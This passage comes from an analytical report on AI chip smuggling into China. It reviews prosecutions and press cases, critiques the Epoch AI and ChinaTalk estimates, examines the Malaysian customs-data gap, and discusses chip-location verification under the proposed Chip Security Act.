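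C4ADS considers these numbers almost certainly too low because it counted only chips that the documents named, which leaves out mislabelled shipments. The university purchases show that some of the demand is for very small lots, which fits what dealers told reporters in 2024, but these purchases don't show how much larger buyers acquire.

Chinese financing filings can also help locate chips after they arrive. Grunewald cites filings which indicate that Moonshot AI, the developer of the Kimi models, rents banned Nvidia servers inside China from a drone distributor, which had bought them from a subsidiary of an online liquor seller. Moonshot disputes the filings.

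### What Nvidia and the US government say

In May 2025 Jensen Huang said there was no evidence that AI chips were being diverted. After the Super Micro indictment in March 2026, an Nvidia spokesperson told Axios that diversion was "a losing proposition" because Nvidia provides no service or support for smuggled systems. Axios' *AI chip smuggling signals strong Chinese demand* notes that the White House had also played down smuggling. But BIS officials testified in 2026 that smuggling was happening.

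Huang was less certain by December 2026. In his opening statement to two House committees on 1 December, he said that Megaspeed "did not divert chips to China, to the best of my knowledge". In the Senate version two days later, this became "I did not believe Megaspeed was diverting chips to China". Hanson (2026) points out in *Jensen Huang shifts Megaspeed defense ahead of Senate testimony* that a later finding of diversion would not necessarily contradict the second wording. In the same testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) wrote that "no company alone can stop smuggling". Nvidia's position is now close to an admission that some smuggling occurs, but the company has not estimated the amount.

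The government has not published an overall figure either. The closest it has come is the joint statement on Megaspeed, which mentions 17 defendants in six investigations and "billions of dollars' worth of semiconductors". The Super Micro case alone involves $2.5 billion of alleged diversion, so the total in the statement may not be much larger. The statement also covers only what prosecutors have charged and does not estimate what they have missed.

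The table gives the main figures. The rows overlap and measure different things, so they should not be added together.

| Case | Amount | Approximate chips | What the figure measures | Latest reported status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore (Aperia and Li) | $390 million | 9,000 to 13,000 | Servers sent to Malaysia; final destination unclear | Fraud charges pending; Wei pleaded not guilty |
| Financial Times, 2025 | Over $1 billion | 22,000 to 33,000 | Sales to Chinese buyers in about three months | Press report |
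| Super Micro, whole scheme | $2.5 billion | 56,000 to 83,000 | Servers allegedly diverted | One guilty plea; Liaw's trial due in March 2027 |
| Super Micro, explicit arrivals | $510 million | 11,000 to 17,000 | Servers that prosecutors say reached China | Part of the same case |
| Megaspeed | Not given | 50,000 | Chips not found in the first audit; Nvidia says it later found substantially all | Criminal investigation; company denies smuggling |
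| Alice Huang's alleged network | At least $7.5 billion | 240,000 | Chips supplied to Chinese companies, possibly including rentals | Press report |
| Shanghai rack | Not given | 72 | Chips installed in China | Gigabyte says it shipped the rack to Malaysia |
| Malaysian airport seizures | 102 servers | 800 | Chips stopped in transit | Under investigation |
| C4ADS, universities | $1.7 million | 56 | Chips bought by Chinese institutions | Research finding |
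| C4ADS, shipments | $13.4 million | 300 to 450 | Chips sent to Hong Kong and mainland China | Research finding |

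## The estimates of 2026 and how they compare

Epoch AI estimated the total by starting from the known cases, discounting the doubtful ones, and allowing for undiscovered smuggling. It compared the result with a separate calculation based on sales inside China. In April 2026 it concluded that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100e into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is roughly 3% of the world's AI computing power, about as much as the American AI company xAI had at the time.

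### From alleged cases to a total

The diversion calculation starts from twelve alleged cases involving about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. Super Micro accounts for 141,000 H100e and Megaspeed for 111,000, together almost 90% of the total. Both include many B200s, each of which Epoch AI counts as about 2.5 H100e. The list has separate entries for Aperia ($250 million) and Li Ming ($140 million), which add up to the $390 million in the Singapore case, so the list doesn't count that case twice.

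Epoch AI then discounts the two big cases, assuming that China received between half and all of the $2.5 billion worth of Super Micro servers and between none and all of Megaspeed's 50,000 missing chips. The middle of each range gives about 106,000 H100e for Super Micro and 55,000 H100e for Megaspeed. The other ten cases add 30,000 H100e, for a total of about 190,000.

The model also multiplies by 0.8, because some of the reporting may be wrong, and divides by the detection rate, the share of all diverted chips that has come to light. The median detection rate is about 25%:

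190,000 × 0.8 ÷ 0.25 ≈ 610,000 H100e

The full simulation gives a median of 530,000 and a 90% interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million. The same calculation gives about 1.5 million with a detection rate of 10% and 190,000 with a rate of 80%.

Epoch AI puts the top of its range for the detection rate at 80% in the main text but 60% in a note. The model probably uses 60%. If the rate is lognormal, a range of 10% to 60% has a median of √(0.10 × 0.60), or 24.5%, which matches the median in the note. A range of 10% to 80% would have a median of 28%. With 60%, the calculation above gives about 250,000, and uncertainty about the detection rate accounts for roughly two thirds of the variance of the diversion estimate on a logarithmic scale.

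There is little evidence for the 25% detection rate. Epoch AI was influenced by the rates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%), neither of which involves chips. It argues that chip smuggling is easier to detect than many other illicit trades, because catching a repeat offender can expose years of earlier transactions. The Super Micro indictment, for example, covers a scheme that allegedly began in 2023. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, has said of the smuggling it catches that "we're concerned it's just the tip of the iceberg", according to the Center for AI Safety's *Why America Needs the Chip Security Act*. That fits a low detection rate, but Kessler did not give a number.

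A fixed detection rate also makes the estimate very sensitive to new cases. Dividing 0.8 by 0.25 gives 3.2, so every H100e that prosecutors or reporters discover adds more than three to the total. Super Micro alone contributes about 340,000 of the 610,000 above. The same calculation before the March 2026 indictment, with the same detection rate, would have given about 270,000. But the indictment revealed chips that had already left the supply chain, so it was partly evidence that the detection rate was higher than people had thought. Epoch AI chose its range after the indictment and may have allowed for this, but nobody can check whether it allowed for enough.

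The allegation that Alice Huang's network moved 240,000 chips appeared seven months after the estimate and raises the same problem. Epoch AI's median for all smuggling through 2025 is 466,000 chips. If the allegation is accurate and all those chips arrived by the end of 2025, they and the roughly 60,000 from Super Micro would make up over 60% of the median. In that case, either the detection rate is now far above 25% or the true total is far above 466,000.

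### From dealers to a total

For the resale calculation, Epoch AI adapted Grunewald and Fist's model of dealers inside China. For 2024 it kept their ranges for the number of dealers and sales per dealer. For 2025 it widened the range for the number of dealers to between 20 and 200, because fewer reporters had counted them that year.

Epoch AI's model also allows for much larger sellers between April and July 2025, when the United States was blocking sales of the H20. The Financial Times reported that one dealer, Gate of the Era, sold almost $400 million worth of chips in that period. At $30,000 to $45,000 a chip, that is about 9,000 to 13,000 chips in a quarter, so the model includes a few dealers selling at a rate of 40,000 a year. Epoch AI guesses that dealers handle 82% of the chips, and it raises the total by another 22% to include buyers who arrange their own smuggling.

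Epoch AI's median estimate is 700,000 H100e, with a 90% interval from 230,000 to 2.3 million. This is higher than an extension of the 2025 paper would suggest, partly because Epoch AI lets sales differ between dealers within each run of the simulation. If sales per dealer are lognormal, the range for 2024 implies that the median dealer sells about 1,560 chips a year but the mean is about 2,700, because a few dealers sell so many. Most runs include some of these very large sellers, which raises average sales per dealer in a typical run towards that mean. Letting sales differ is more realistic, but it raises the median estimate without any new evidence about dealers.

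The resale estimate can't confirm the 2025 estimate, because most of it depends on the same assumption about sales per dealer. The evidence for that assumption was already weak.

### Why the combined range is too narrow

To combine the two calculations, Epoch AI samples a total from each and takes a weighted average, with more weight on the diversion calculation. Repeating this many times produces the published median of 660,000 and the interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million, which is narrower than the interval from either calculation alone.

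Averaging narrows the range because a high draw from one side is often paired with a low draw from the other, and the two partly cancel out. The published figures fit this explanation. If diversion gets 60% of the weight and the draws are independent, two lognormal distributions like these give a median of about 660,000 and an interval of roughly 290,000 to 1.5 million. If the errors on the two sides always moved together, the median would be about 600,000 and the interval about 200,000 to 1.9 million.

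The errors on the two sides are probably partly correlated. Five of the twelve cases appear on both sides, and Epoch AI acknowledges that the chips in the Financial Times report may overlap with those in the Super Micro indictment. Both sides also depend on what a small number of journalists found. However, a wrong guess about the detection rate would not affect the number of dealers. The published interval is probably somewhat too narrow, especially at the lower end.

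Epoch AI also writes that the true total is "almost certain" to exceed 300,000 H100e, but its interval starts at 290,000, which leaves a chance of more than 5% that the total is below 300,000. The known cases don't support that minimum either, since they come to about 150,000 after the discounts.

### The ChinaTalk estimate

Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at ChinaTalk, estimated that smugglers had brought 452,000 H100e into China, with a 90% interval from 193,500 to 1,345,000. Epoch AI dates this estimate to April 2025 but must mean April 2026, because Zakaria discusses the Super Micro indictment of March 2026. The two estimates therefore come from about the same time and draw on much of the same news.

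Zakaria took Grunewald and Fist's figure of 140,000 for 2024 and added a median estimate of 312,000 H100e for 2025 from a new Monte Carlo simulation. The simulation had given 240,000 before the Super Micro news. Because one case raised the median by 30%, the 90% interval for 2025, 176,000 to 565,000, looks too narrow. Zakaria warns that the results are not "to be taken as gospel".

The total of 452,000 is also a little low because Zakaria added the medians for the two years. When distributions are skewed like these, the median of the sum is higher than the sum of the medians. Zakaria also added the two lower ends and the two upper ends, which makes the combined interval too wide unless the estimates for both years are wrong in the same direction.

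The table compares the estimates, with 90% intervals in brackets. ChinaTalk's figures for both years include Grunewald and Fist's figures for 2024. Epoch AI calculated the total in chips.

| Period and unit | Grunewald and Fist | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, chips | 136,000 (17,000 to 772,000) | Same figure, rounded | 169,000 (66,000 to 440,000) |
| 2024, H100e | 103,000 (13,000 to 599,000) | 140,000 (17,500 to 780,000) | 159,000 (64,000 to 419,000) |
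| 2025, chips | None | 216,000 (123,000 to 388,000) | 280,000 (110,000 to 751,000) |
| 2025, H100e | None | 312,000 (176,000 to 565,000) | 480,000 (189,000 to 1,289,000) |
| Both years, chips | None | 378,000 (191,000 to 1,012,000) | 466,000 (211,000 to 1,086,000) |
| Both years, H100e | None | 452,000 (193,500 to 1,345,000) | 663,000 (294,000 to 1,593,000) |

Epoch AI's total is 23% higher than ChinaTalk's in chips but 47% higher in H100e. Most of the difference comes from assumptions about which chips were smuggled in 2025. Epoch AI assumes about half were B200s or the newer B300s, so the average chip counts as 1.7 H100e. ChinaTalk's average is 1.4, which implies that about 30% were B200s. The Financial Times provides some evidence for the higher share, as it described the B200 as the most sought-after and widely available chip on the black market.

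Even H100e may understate what the newest chips can do. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* explains that comparisons usually use 8-bit arithmetic, while Blackwell chips such as the B200 can also do 4-bit calculations about twice as fast. Memory speed often limits how fast a chip can run a trained model, and Blackwell chips read from memory at 8 terabytes a second, compared with 4.8 for the best chips of the previous generation. But Nvidia does not service smuggled chips, so their owners may get less out of them than the specifications suggest.

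### The gap in Malaysia's trade figures

Customs records provide evidence that doesn't depend on a prosecutor or journalist finding a particular scheme. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz) compares Chinese and Malaysian records of the same trade. China reported importing $3.8 billion of servers from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia reported exporting only $0.6 billion to China. If the $3.2 billion gap were all AI servers at the prices used above, it would represent about 71,000 to 107,000 chips, or 15 to 23% of Epoch AI's median count for those years.

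Smuggling could easily produce such a gap. An exporter in Malaysia has a reason to hide the servers from local customs. In the October seizure, for example, the paperwork listed them as electric components. The Chinese importer can declare the servers honestly because buying them breaks no Chinese law. Plenty of hardware also passed through Malaysia. Taiwan exported $1.87 billion of computers there in March 2025 alone, according to Tom's Hardware.

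However, legal trade can also produce a gap. China generally records imports by the country where the goods were made, while exporting countries record where they sent them. Suppose a factory in Malaysia sells a server to a distributor in Hong Kong, who resells it in Shenzhen. Malaysia records an export to Hong Kong, but China records an import from Malaysia. Malaysia makes servers on a large scale. TrendForce reports that Super Micro's new capacity in Johor began shipping in late 2024 and can produce up to 5,000 server racks a month. Some of the servers in the gap may have contained no AI chips, or contained H20s that were still legal to sell.

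Differences in timing and in how customs officers classify computers can add to the gap. Import values usually include freight and insurance, which normally adds only a few per cent, too little to explain why one country's figure is more than six times the other's.

The gap could also miss smuggled chips. Chinese statistics may record a server built by a Taiwanese company and smuggled through Malaysia as an import from Taiwan. If the smuggler mislabels it at the Chinese border too, it will not be recorded as a server. The $3.2 billion is therefore neither a minimum nor a maximum for smuggling through Malaysia, but it makes a flow of tens of thousands of chips more plausible.

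The two-year totals do not show whether the gap narrowed after Malaysia began requiring permits for AI chip exports on 14 July 2025. Monthly figures would help test whether smuggling caused most of the gap. If it did, the gap should have shrunk as smugglers stopped or moved to other countries, whereas legal sales of ordinary servers through Hong Kong should have continued as before.

### Smuggling's share of China's computing power, and 2026

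Epoch AI's median estimate implies that smuggled chips provide roughly a third of China's AI computing power. The share is 16% in Zakaria's figures for ChinaTalk, mainly because they include chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Zakaria's total is about 2.8 million H100 equivalents: 1,026,000 rented, 904,000 from Chinese chip designers, 460,000 bought legally from foreign companies and 452,000 smuggled. Without the rented chips, the smuggled share rises to 25%.

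Nick Corvino, also at ChinaTalk, made a separate estimate of the total, based on what Chinese companies would need to train and run their models, and got nearly the same number. This supports the total but does little to confirm the smuggled part, because the total would be the same if smuggling were only half as large and remote access somewhat larger.

In November 2026, Grunewald wrote that smuggled and remotely accessed chips together "probably make up almost half" of China's AI computing power. Zakaria's figures add up to 52%, with 36% from chips rented remotely and 16% from smuggled chips. If that division is about right, smuggling provides less computing power than legal renting, though both give Chinese companies access to chips they can't freely import.

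None of the estimates in the table covers 2026. The closest is Grunewald's forecast, made early in the year, that China would acquire computing power equal to about 320,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips. About 60% would come from legally imported H200s and 25% from Huawei. The remaining 15% covered smuggled chips and Huawei chips that proxies had illegally manufactured outside China. If one B300 equals about 2.5 H100s, that 15% is 120,000 H100e, so the forecast for smuggling alone was below that and less than a quarter of Epoch AI's estimate for 2025.

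The forecast for legal imports was far too high. At the same conversion rate, it implied about 480,000 H200s for the year, more than ten times Grunewald's November estimate of about 40,000. Buyers who could not get an H200 legally still had a reason to look for smuggled chips, so the low forecast for smuggling may also be wrong.

On the other hand, Epoch AI points out that the authorities recently disrupted several large smuggling operations, which may have reduced the flow. It also notes that China restricted imports of the H20 after Washington lifted its own restrictions, and that the effect on black-market demand is unclear. The evidence is still too weak to say whether smugglers moved more chips in 2026 than in 2025.

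### Data that could narrow the range

Better export records would help most with the problem BIS had in 2023, when it did not know where exported chips were supposed to be. On 16 November 2026 it issued rules requiring licences for semiconductor shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, according to WireScreen's *The Malaysia–Hong Kong–Russia Chip Pipeline*. BIS could learn from licence applications who is supposed to receive new chips in the countries that appear most often in the smuggling cases. It will not learn from them what happened to chips exported before the rules, and a buyer can still lie on the application.

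Auditors could then compare the serial numbers of the chips in a data centre with those on the export records. Megaspeed's promised census would test this on a large scale, and Gigabyte has already shown with the Shanghai rack that a manufacturer can trace hardware found in China. But inspectors would need to check more than labels, because the Super Micro case allegedly involved dummy servers with transplanted stickers. They would also have to choose sites at random so that researchers could estimate the total from the results.

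More tips would be less useful for this purpose. In May 2026 the Senate unanimously passed a bill to reward people who report illegal exports (Office of Senator Warner, *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China*, 2026). If it becomes law, the bill should reveal more cases, but researchers would still have to guess what share of all smuggling those cases made up.

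Location checks could cover many more chips than inspectors can visit. In one method, a trusted server at a known place sends a message to a chip and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. A chip in Shanghai, nearly 4,000 kilometres from Johor, could not reply to a server in Johor that quickly. A chip's owner could make it seem farther away by delaying the reply, but could not make it seem closer unless someone had copied the secret key that identifies it. The owner could also disconnect the chip, so any chip that doesn't reply would still need an inspection.

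The Chip Security Act would require exporters to verify where their chips are. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) lists several methods, including timed messages of this kind, periodic on-site audits, and certifications by American companies that keep control of their chips. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the version a House committee passed in March 2026 neither requires all of these methods nor requires the audits to be random. If the Commerce Department accepted scheduled audits alone, the law would produce much weaker evidence about how many chips are smuggled than if the department required location checks on every chip.

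Nvidia's trade association called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said Nvidia representatives had privately told him the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment on his account. Nvidia already offers Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres. It could indicate which country a chip is in, but a smuggler has no reason to use it.

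The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42–0 on 26 March 2026, according to wtfvote.us' *Chip Security Act*, a week after the Super Micro indictment made it more urgent. By July, senators planned to include it in the annual defence bill, according to the Office of Senator Banks' *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026). On 3 December, Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reported that the chair of the Senate Banking Committee had signalled support for a group of chip bills that committee members wanted in the final defence bill. The Act was not yet law at that date. The House committee's version gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement, so even if Congress passes it in December 2026, the first systematic location data may not arrive until the end of 2027.
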